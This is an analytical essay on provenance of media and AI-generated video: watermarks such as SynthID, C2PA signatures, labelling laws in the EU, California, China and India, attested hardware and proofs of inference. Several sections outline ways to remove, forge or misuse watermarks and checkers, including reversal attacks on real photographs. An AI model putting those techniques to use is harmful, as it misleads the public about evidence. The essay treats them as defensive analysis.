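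Video needs more care because it has many frames, 1,800 in the witness's 60 seconds. If a checker tested each frame separately and flagged the video whenever one passed the threshold, it would wrongly flag her genuine video about 83% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰), assuming the frames' errors were independent. A checker therefore has to combine the frames into one score, but this can hide a few generated seconds in a long real recording. Gowal and colleagues list partly marked media among the problems they still have to work on.

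### Who marks their output, and who has to

Google puts its SynthID watermark in all images its AI systems generate, and by October 2025 it had marked over ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI has signed pictures since 2024, and in 2026 it added SynthID to pictures and then to sound. The news site Glitchwire reports that the voice company ElevenLabs, the chip maker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao are also adopting SynthID, and that Google is building SynthID detection into its search engine and the Chrome browser.

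Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

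The code of practice is voluntary, but the Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories agree to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and to offer the public a free way to check for them. IPTC notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. It also notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each company's checker in turn. Signatories must make their checkers work together by 2 February 2027.

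About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs. Others, such as Lufthansa, signed only the part about labelling the AI material they publish. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the common technical standards for marking and detection are still unfinished, and that in October Poland became the first member state with a working national office to enforce the Act.

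Users of these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes, but the Act exempts people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. If the arrest had happened in Lyon, the service would have had to mark the clip, but the private individual who posted it would have had no duty under Article 50 to disclose that it was AI-generated. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission's final guidelines count a realistic portrait of an invented person as a deepfake, so a business that published the fake "Judge Coleman" arrest would have had to label it.

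Other jurisdictions have chosen different rules:

- **California.** Young and colleagues, writing in January 2026, gave August 2026 as the start date for AI providers. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure with their name, the system's version and the creation date, let users add a visible one, and offer a public checker. From January 2027, large platforms must look for such records, keep them where technically feasible and show them to users.
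- **China.** Providers must put conspicuous labels on generated material that could mislead the public, and nobody may delete or hide the labels. Since September 2025 they have also had to put a hidden label in the file's metadata.
- **India.** A 2025 draft proposed labels covering 10% of a picture's area or a recording's length. The rules that the government adopted in February 2026 require prominent labels but set no minimum size.

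California law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues argue that it isn't feasible, because novices can erase visible labels and skilled attackers can remove even the best hidden ones.

### What open-weight models leave unmarked

Often there is no watermark to remove. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the files that make up the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Wan2.2, one of the video generators that Chou and colleagues timed, is open-weight. The person running such a model controls every step. SynthID is a separate program that works on finished pictures, so that person can choose not to run it or anything like it.

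Some researchers build the mark into the generation process, which makes it harder to leave out by accident. But Jia and colleagues note that people can still run a model without the marking component, and that one company's checker may not detect another's marks.

According to Reed Smith, the EU guidelines apply Article 50 to complete open-source systems but exempt components, including models that are not complete systems on their own. From January 2027, California will forbid hosting sites to knowingly offer generators that don't add disclosures, but copies that people have already downloaded will still work.

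### Removing a watermark

How well a watermark survives depends on how the picture is changed. Jia and colleagues collected results from a benchmark that marked pictures with several published systems and then changed them with AI tools. The table shows the percentage of marked pictures in which the detector still found the mark, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The benchmark did not include SynthID.

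| Watermark | After an AI model redrew the picture | After an AI edit of the whole picture | After an AI edit of one part | After conversion to video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark | 21.7% | 69.0% | 68.2% | 39.6% |
| StegaStamp | 91.6% | 78.7% | 99.0% | 30.9% |
| VINE-R | 99.8% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 36.3% |

The last column matters most for the arrest. A forger could generate a still of the man swinging at the officer and then have another tool animate it. In this benchmark, a still's watermark usually did not survive animation. If the second tool added its own mark, the clip would be traceable to that tool, but an open-weight tool might add none.

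Google aims to make removing its SynthID watermark difficult on a large scale for people who can only send pictures to its checker. It doesn't expect to stop a determined attacker who has the decoder. *MarkNull* (2026) presents a removal method and an attack on SynthID, tested on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator, with Google's Gemini assistant as the checker. That is too few pictures to settle how often an attack works, because even a method that succeeded on all 20 could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 86%.

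Success rates also vary widely from one method to another. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026), one method that redraws pictures removed the mark from 2 of 186, and another from 334 of 500. The paper also reports that removal leaves traces, and detectors trained to recognise each method's output caught both of these methods. Such traces in the arrest clip would be hard to explain innocently. A new removal method would probably leave traces that the detectors had not learned, much as detectors trained on old generators fail on new ones.

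### Putting a watermark on something real

Somebody who wants to discredit the witness would instead want to put an AI company's mark on her genuine picture. Jia and colleagues describe an audit of watermarks in one family of image generators, which found that a single marked picture can be enough to imitate the mark, without access to the model or any secret key.

Google's main defence is to make the signal depend on the picture, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. A service can also keep a database of compact descriptions of everything it generates, and accept a mark as its own only if the picture matches an entry. The witness's photograph would have no entry. Gowal and colleagues explored this combination, and noted that a larger database is more expensive and produces more false matches.

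Public checkers help attackers, who can submit altered versions of a picture and learn from each answer. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a checker opens to the public. But the European code calls for signatories to provide a public checker, because a mark that only its maker can read is of little use to a journalist. Limiting queries and giving a plain yes or no instead of a score would slow attackers.

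### Sixty combinations

Since each kind of mark can fail, the Microsoft team examined how to combine them. They considered media that a secure online service had generated, signed and watermarked. The service also stored a copy of the manifest and a *fingerprint*, a soft hash that stays the same through small edits. The team then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get, allowing for attacks and faults, and found 20 that gave high confidence. Their table of outcomes breaks down as follows:

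| Manifest attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Present, but its hash doesn't match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

When the attached manifest matches, the watermark and fingerprint make no difference. In the other four high-confidence cases, the watermark leads the checker to the stored copy of the manifest, and confidence is high because the exact hash in that copy matches the file. A fingerprint never produces high confidence, because a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint.

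All 20 therefore require media whose content has not changed since the service signed it. If a website recompresses the arrest clip, the original marks can support only low confidence, even if the watermark is perfectly readable. The figure of 20 in 60 is not a success rate, because Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable record until C2PA is more common.

The Microsoft team recommends that public checkers show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic experts. OpenAI's checker, by contrast, is meant to find watermarks in files that have lost their manifests. OpenAI's approach is more useful for the recompressed arrest clip, because a SynthID reading with a 0.1% false-alarm rate is strong evidence that the picture went through an AI service. The Microsoft team's caution makes more sense when somebody is trying to mislead the checker.

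### Making a real photograph look synthetic

In a "reversal" attack, somebody gets an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The attacker doesn't need to forge a mark because the tool adds a genuine one. Suppose a friend of the officer has a tool change a patch of sky in the witness's photograph and posts a screenshot of the result. The screenshot has no manifest, but anybody who checks it finds the AI company's watermark, and the friend announces that the photograph of the arrest is AI-generated.

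The watermark was genuine and the checker read it correctly. The false-alarm rate gives no protection here because it measures only accidental errors. The screenshot omitted the manifest, which contained everything the public needs to know, including that only the sky changed.

Young and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker generates a close imitation from the real photograph. Detection software correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker cites that result to dispute the original. They consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection. The witness's timestamp would also help, since the hash she sent on Tuesday evening would show that her version existed before the edited one appeared.

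Cruder labels are even easier to abuse, because anyone can paste an "AI" icon onto a real picture or write "AI-generated" into its ordinary metadata. Young and colleagues fear that laws like California's, which require platforms to show any record that follows a widely adopted specification, will spread this unsigned metadata along with secure manifests.

### When there is no mark

Most disputed clips will arrive without any mark, and the lack of one is only weak evidence that a clip is real. Suppose that 30% of the clips in circulation are generated, that 40% of those still carry a readable mark, and that no real clip does. Out of 100 clips, 12 are generated and marked, 18 are generated and unmarked, and 70 are real. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a clip is generated from 30% to 18/88, or about 20%.

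The 40% is an invented figure, but there is some evidence from images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's checker on images posted on X. The checker flagged none of the real images. The first AI-generated images with SynthID appeared on 25 April 2026, and from then on the checker found the watermark in 36 of 55 AI-generated images (65%). It found no C2PA manifests, because X removes them. Some of the images it missed may have been made before OpenAI finished introducing the watermark. At a rate of 65%, the chance that an unmarked clip is AI-generated falls to about 13%.

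That is an average over everybody who posts AI material, most of whom have no reason to hide that it is AI-generated. Labels work best on material that nobody is trying to pass off as real. Someone who makes a fake video of an arrest has a reason to avoid them. If only 5% of such people leave a readable mark, the chance that an unmarked clip is generated is 29%, barely lower than before checking for a mark.

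A similar calculation works for a missing camera signature. Suppose again that 30% of clips are generated, that cameras have signed 2% of the real ones, and that nobody has forged a signature. Out of every 100 clips, 30 generated ones and 68.6 real ones are then unsigned, so an unsigned clip has a 30.4% chance of being generated, barely more than the 30% chance for any clip.

The more cameras sign their footage, the more likely it is that an unsigned clip is AI-generated. If half of all real clips carried a signature, an unsigned clip would have a 46% chance of being generated. If 90% did, the chance would be 81%. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned material as they get used to seeing signed media.

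A police spokesman could exploit this today by announcing that the witness's video "carries no Content Credentials". The statement would be true, and it would sound damaging to anyone who believes that real videos normally have them. Even if 90% of real clips carried a signature, that figure would not apply to her video if her phone never signs video. The video would be unsigned whether or not it was genuine, so the missing signature would not be evidence against it, and the chance that it is generated would stay at 30%. To judge the spokesman's point, people need to know whether her phone would have signed a genuine video and whether the website would have kept the signature.

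## Why a scheme for recordings cannot vouch for AI output

The maker of the generated clip can take the same precautions as a careful witness. Suppose he does so openly on Thursday afternoon. At 2:00 pm he copies the latest value from quicknet, the beacon that publishes every three seconds, into his description of the scene, and asks for a bystander holding a sheet of paper with that value on it. *Proof of posteriority* similarly recommends keeping a Bitcoin hash in view while filming a rental car. Wan2.2 needs about two minutes to generate a five-second clip, and at 2:03 he sends the file's hash to a public record.

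Both bounds are correct. Nobody knew the value before 2:00, so he made the clip after that, and the hash arrived at 2:03, so he had finished by then. But the bounds apply to when a computer generated the clip, not to the arrest, which had taken place two days earlier.

The maker could strengthen the lower bound. The writing on the paper is weak evidence, because he could have pasted it onto an older clip. Many generators start from random noise, which the software derives from a number called the *seed*. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) computes the seed from the author's identity, the prompt and the model version, so that people can prove a generated picture is theirs. If the maker added the beacon value to that calculation, the noise and every pixel would depend on it. Anyone with the same open-weight model could rerun the generation and compare the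 results, allowing for small differences between chips. Using the seed would achieve Bennett's aim, which was for the beacon to influence the scene in ways that are hard to add later, more thoroughly than shining a laser on a wall.

Dating a computation can be useful. If the police presented this clip as Tuesday's body-camera footage, its Thursday lower bound would show that the claim was false. But the officer's friend could avoid this by running the same procedure at 6:20 on Tuesday evening. His clip would then get a correct window of a few minutes, even though the punch it shows never happened.

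### The premise about light

Written out, the argument for the friend's clip has four steps:

1. Nobody knew the beacon's value before 6:20.
2. The pixels depend on that value.
3. The file's hash reached the public record by 6:23.
4. Therefore somebody made the file between 6:20 and 6:23.

None of these mentions a camera or a street. To conclude that the man swung at the officer between 6:20 and 6:23, a viewer must also accept that light from the event made the pixels.

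Bennett gets that premise by elimination. A video that responds to the beacon is either filmed or rendered, so if nobody could have rendered it before the hash arrived, somebody must have filmed it. With AI output, a computer did render the video in time, so the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that somebody filmed it.

Passing the test multiplies the odds that a video is real by the share of real recordings that pass divided by the share of generated videos that pass. Suppose 95% of real recordings pass. If only one generated video in 10,000 meets the deadline, the factor is 9,500. If 95% of generated videos meet it too, the factor is 1, and a viewer learns nothing about whether a camera recorded the video. Both hashes still match and both times are still right, so checking them again doesn't help.

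A time bracket can sometimes prove that a clip is synthetic. Suppose a 60-second clip depends on the beacon value from its first frame, and its hash arrives 20 seconds after the value came out. Nobody can film 60 seconds of action in 20 seconds, but a generator running at three times real time can produce it. The clip must then be synthetic, unless somebody filmed 20 seconds and slowed them down. The test is reliable only when the maker wants to prove that the clip is generated, because anyone else can avoid it by waiting a minute before sending the hash.

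### A generator has no sensor

A capture signature cannot vouch for a generated clip because it is meant to certify data that a sensor recorded from light, and a generator has no sensor. The maker could get a camera's key to sign the clip, but that signature would be a forgery. Filming the clip on a monitor with a signing camera would produce a genuine signature, but it would only certify a recording of a screen.

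*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) ties the signature to the camera's physical sensor, which an AI generator lacks. The light-sensitive points on a sensor never respond quite equally, so the factory stores a correction map in each professional camera. Ryan's design uses a hash of this map to identify the camera. The camera encrypts the hash, and the manufacturer checks it without seeing the picture. A group of press-freedom and fact-checking organisations would keep the resulting records on a shared ledger, so they would survive even if a website stripped the file's metadata.

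Ryan limits the claim to "this came from a camera, not Midjourney", so staged photographs pass. A generator has no equivalent map. A model is a file whose copies are all identical, and two people who run it with the same prompt and seed get practically the same picture. Any proof about generated media has to come from whoever ran the model, the chip it ran on, or the calculation itself.

### The word of the service

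The simplest proof is the signature that many AI services already attach to their files, which supports the claim that a named service produced the file. The service is in a good position to make that claim because its own computers generated every pixel, whereas a camera company does not witness the events its cameras record. Young and colleagues conclude that when Microsoft both generates and signs a file online, it can affirm that the statements in the manifest are accurate, as well as unchanged since signing.

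Suppose the prosecution shows the jury an AI-enhanced version of the body-camera footage, in which the officer's face is sharper. The defence wants to know which model enhanced it and whether anybody edited the result. A signature from the company that supplied the enhanced footage can show what the company claims about this, but not whether the claim is true.

AI companies also have ordinary reasons to misstate what they ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without customers noticing, including substituting a smaller model, storing the model's numbers less precisely and skipping layers. To settle such doubts, a provider has to show that a given model produced a given output from a given input, which it can do with special hardware or a mathematical proof.

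### Chips that report what they ran

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The hardware encrypts its memory with keys that the operator never has. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes the software and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This signed report is called an *attestation*. An outsider can compare the hash with that of the published software before trusting the program's output.

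Large models need graphics chips as well as a central processor, so both must be protected. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a machine that combines Intel's protected environment with Nvidia's. Data stay encrypted as they move between the chips, and the graphics chip releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

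An attestation of the software does not by itself cover a particular output. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a certificate for each run, signed by a security chip. The certificate contains hashes of the request, the response and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), along with the time, the device and the software version. Each certificate links to the previous one, like the receipts of Haber and Stornetta. Attesting every output separately would be slow, so *KNOX* (2026) has the protected program create its own signing key at startup. One attestation covers this key, which the program then uses to sign each result.

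For the courtroom picture, the certificate would contain hashes of the original footage, the model and the enhanced version. If the body camera had also signed the original, the jury would have a connected record from the sensor to the exhibit. That record still wouldn't show that the sharper face is accurate, since the model may have added features that the footage didn't contain.

Attestation can now run with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid ran language models with and without the protection on the same machine, using eight B200 chips, the type on which Chou and colleagues timed their video generators. The protection reduced output by about 1 to 3% with the right settings and by 30 to 40% with standard software. Most of the avoidable loss came from sending instructions to the graphics chip, because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a synthetic test, a program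 that sent 181 instructions separately at every step ran 2.4 times slower under protection, but only 4% slower when it bundled them into one.

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security. Song objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and that it excludes providers who use other chips, such as Google's TPUs. Attestation is very useful to a sceptic who distrusts the AI company but trusts Intel and Nvidia, and less useful to one who suspects that a government could pressure all three.

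### Proving the calculation

A *proof of inference* removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and attaches to each output a proof that the committed model computes that output from the stated input. As with the edit proofs described earlier, the provider can keep the weights secret.

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a checker confirm such a sum without adding up the terms. If there are 2ⁿ terms, the prover writes them as the values of a formula *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), where each *x* is 0 or 1, and claims that they add up to *v*.

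1. The prover adds up the terms over every variable except *x*₁ and sends the result, a short polynomial *g*(*x*₁).
2. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *v*, then picks a random number *r* and asks the prover to justify *g*(*r*). This is a sum of the same kind, but half as long.
3. After *n* such rounds a single value of *f* is left, which the checker compares with the committed data.

A prover who claims a false total has to send a wrong polynomial in at least one round. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a random *r* hides the error with probability at most *d* divided by the number of values *r* can take. A sum of a billion terms needs 30 rounds. If *d* is 2 and there are 10³⁸ possible values, the total risk is at most 30 × 2/10³⁸, less than one in 10³⁶.

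A proof is easy to check but takes heavy computation to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while the proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value that the model computes.

Proofs for image generators have required especially large amounts of computation. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proof for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, using a one-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one) and an internal grid of 4 by 4 points, equivalent to a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels. The proof took 19 hours on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. The network that removes noise took 12 of those hours, apparently for a single pass, and a normal picture takes dozens of passes.

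There are cheaper methods that check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values in a hash tree and then reveals those along one path through the network. It compares this with zkLLM, a system that proves the entire calculation. Song has the provider prove a random sample of the blocks of computation. The table gives the reported costs:

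| Method | What the provider proved | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZKTorch* | A 32 by 32 pixel image | 19 hours | 146 MB | 17 minutes |
| zkLLM | One run of a language model with 7 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes | 183 KB | 2.4 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | One path through a language model | About 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds |
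| Song | A sample of the work in a 0.6-billion-parameter language model | 7.5 minutes | 8 MB | 10 milliseconds |

Proof times for text models have been falling very quickly. In 2025 *ZKTorch* needed 44 minutes to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter language model on a single token. Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the vendor Attestable of proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. These speeds differ by a factor of roughly 140,000, but that is only a rough indication because the hardware and security settings also differ. Image and video generators also consist largely of matrix multiplications, so they should benefit from some of the same techniques.

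Sampling can miss a small falsification, which matters when the output is evidence. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the proof covers *k* random blocks, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song's default sets σ at one half and uses 105 samples for each kind of check. The chance of missing that much bad work is then 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and even a provider who retries 2⁶⁴ times in private has less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding. But a provider who falsifies slightly less than half the work is within the tolerance. Lowering σ to a tenth requires 691 samples for each kind of check, so the proof takes 6.6 times the resources. That would be enough for a customer who suspects the provider of using a cheaper model, but not for the defence lawyer, because changing who swings first might alter only a small share of the pixels.

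Song points out that complete proofs usually cover a version of the model that works in whole numbers, while the real service uses rounded decimals. A tiny rounding difference can change a pixel in a picture and therefore the file's hash, so the service would probably have to give its customer the picture made by the whole-number version.

The proof also has to be tied to the finished picture. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) proves only selected layers of an image generator and links the proof to the picture with a soft hash, so somebody could presumably retouch the picture slightly and keep the proof. *ZKTorch* uses an elliptic curve of about 254 bits, close to the size that Valsorda suspects is weak, but Xia and colleagues describe other systems that use hashes instead.

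### Which key is easier to guard

An AI service keeps the secret keys it depends on in a building it controls, but a phone or camera maker puts its keys in devices owned by strangers, some of whom may want to forge pictures.

An AI service also has the advantage of far fewer keys to protect. Suppose a manufacturer has sold ten million signing phones, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being made to sign a false picture. On average, ten phones a year would sign forgeries. An AI service might sign with five keys, and even if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen each year, there would be one theft every 200 years on average. These figures are invented, but the ratio of millions of keys to a handful is realistic. Ryan assumes that extracting the secrets from one well-protected camera costs over $100,000, which would deter a prankster but perhaps not a police department.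 Getting a phone to sign without extracting its key can be much cheaper, as Buchanan showed with the Pixel.

The less informative claim is therefore often better protected. It is easy to secure the claim that a particular service made a file, but that leaves open whether an arrest took place. The claim that a particular camera recorded the scene would help the witness far more, but it depends on a device that the police may have held.

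The advantage disappears when people run generators on their own computers. Young and colleagues expect signing there to leave some AI material with no manifest and some real material marked as synthetic.

Someone who stole an AI service's signing key would have little reason to label his own fakes as AI-generated, but he could use the key to make the witness's real photograph look AI-generated. If the company then revoked the key, honest customers would lose their proofs too, as Nikon's customers did.

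### Who wants the proof to survive

The witness wants people to see her capture signature, so she will keep the original file, complain if a website strips the signature, and send a fresh copy to anyone who asks. The maker of the deceptive clip doesn't want people to see an AI label, so he will recompress the file to try to remove it or choose a generator that doesn't add one.

A witness's video needs a mark that is hard to forge, while a deceptive AI-generated clip needs one that is hard to remove. Digital signatures meet the first requirement but not the second, because anybody can delete a signature from a file. Watermarks are designed to resist removal, which is a harder problem, and a forger can also avoid them altogether. Attested hardware and proofs of inference let a willing provider prove that a model made a file, but they can't force an unwilling provider to disclose it.

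These schemes work when the person holding the file gains from others knowing what it really is, whether the picture is real or synthetic. An illustrator who sells generated pictures may want to keep the proof of authorship, and a company may want to show that it used the model its client paid for. But a police department with genuine body-camera footage of an unjustified punch would be glad if that file lost its signature.

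Laws such as the EU's AI Act make AI services responsible for marking their output because their providers can be fined and have reputations to protect. This covers everyone who uses a compliant service without thinking about labels, but does little about people who seek out a non-compliant one.

### Cameras that generate detail

A sceptic could object that there is no longer a line between recording and generating. Pro Res Zoom, a feature of Google's Pixel 10 phones, magnifies up to 100 times and uses generative AI to fill in missing detail. PhoneArena's *Pixel 10 Pro Res zoom* asks when the result stops being a photograph.

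Suppose the witness stands at the far end of the street and photographs the patrol car's number plate at 100×, using a 5× lens and a 48-megapixel sensor. The phone has to enlarge the lens's view another 20 times in each direction, so it uses one four-hundredth of the sensor, or about 120,000 pixels. If it saves a 12-megapixel picture, software has supplied 99 pixels for every one the sensor measured, so the plate may look sharp but show the wrong number.

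Demosaicing estimates two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary full-size photograph from neighbouring points on the sensor, a few thousandths of a millimetre away. When a generative model produces a number plate, it also draws on what number plates in its training data looked like.

Google addresses this by having the phone record how it made each picture. IPTC, whose vocabulary the phone uses, says that every photograph from the Pixel 10 camera gets the value "computational capture", and that pictures altered with the phone's AI tools get a separate value. According to The Verge Today's *Google pixel 10 pro res zoom ai*, Pro Res Zoom pictures are labelled "edited with AI tools", and the record also shows when the phone merged several frames into a panorama. Google's help page lists a third label, "May have been edited by AI tools", for pictures from apps that record an edit but not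 whether AI did it.

These labels are accurate but crude, since the zoomed number plate and a holiday photo with a litter bin removed get the same wording. Ryan's system gives more detail by listing the operations and scoring how much they changed the picture, and random audits compare the list with the pixels. But the score is a poor guide to how much an edit matters, because altering one digit of a number plate leaves almost all of the picture unchanged.

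Jia and colleagues propose a better rule, that a picture is synthetic for a given question only if a generative step materially changed what the question is about. The witness's zoomed photograph is synthetic evidence of the plate number, but it may be good evidence that an officer was kneeling on a man beside the car. The "AI enhanced" clip of the Alex Pretti shooting is synthetic for the question of whether the gun went off, because somebody added the muzzle flash, but much less so for the question of where the agents were standing.

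By this rule, the objection counts against a capture signature that certifies a picture as simply "real", but not against recordings in general. A zoomed photograph still contains measurements of the street, and a signature can protect them if the phone keeps them separate from what the software added. Apple's digital negative keeps the sensor data, so anyone disputing the plate could check it. A clip made entirely from a typed description contains no such measurements.

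Generative zoom would also interfere with the beacon-controlled close-ups proposed earlier. A verifier checks that the wide view matches the detail from the second lens, so AI-generated detail could make a genuine recording fail. An app for recording these close-ups would have to switch the feature off.

### If every generator signed its output

Another objection is that marking AI output could authenticate real footage indirectly. If every generator signed its output, people could presume that unsigned footage was real, and witnesses wouldn't need special cameras.

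This would take nearly complete coverage. Suppose, as before, that 30% of clips are generated and that no real clip carries an AI label. If a share *m* of the generated clips keep their labels, the chance that an unlabelled clip is generated is

0.3(1 − *m*) / (0.3(1 − *m*) + 0.7).

To bring that down to 1%, *m* has to be at least 97.6%. The labels would have to survive uploads and screenshots, and the 97.6% would have to include most people who make clips to deceive.

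Suppose deceivers make 5% of generated clips and all of them avoid labels, while everybody else's labels survive. An unlabelled clip then has a 2% chance of being generated, down from 30%. Viewers would be right to trust unlabelled clips more on average, but that trust would help the deceivers, who made every fake left in the unlabelled group. Young and colleagues describe the same paradox with detection software, where people trust the software more as it improves, so its misses do more damage.

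Google cites research showing that when only synthetic material carries a label, people wrongly believe that unlabelled material isn't AI, a mistake researchers call the *implied truth effect*. This is why the Pixel 10 labels ordinary photographs too. Google wants people to sort media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, instead of into "AI" and "not AI".

Building the signature into graphics chips, so that no new card could run a generator without marking the result, would not close the gap. Existing cards would still produce unmarked output, and several can generate or alter video at close to live speed. The new chips would also have to recognise a video generator among all the other programs that multiply matrices.

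Google's sorting puts the witness's phone video and an unmarked clip from an open-weight generator in the same category, media without proof. That describes both files accurately and favours neither. Choosing between them would take evidence from outside the files, such as the Tuesday timestamp on her video and the other bystanders' recordings.
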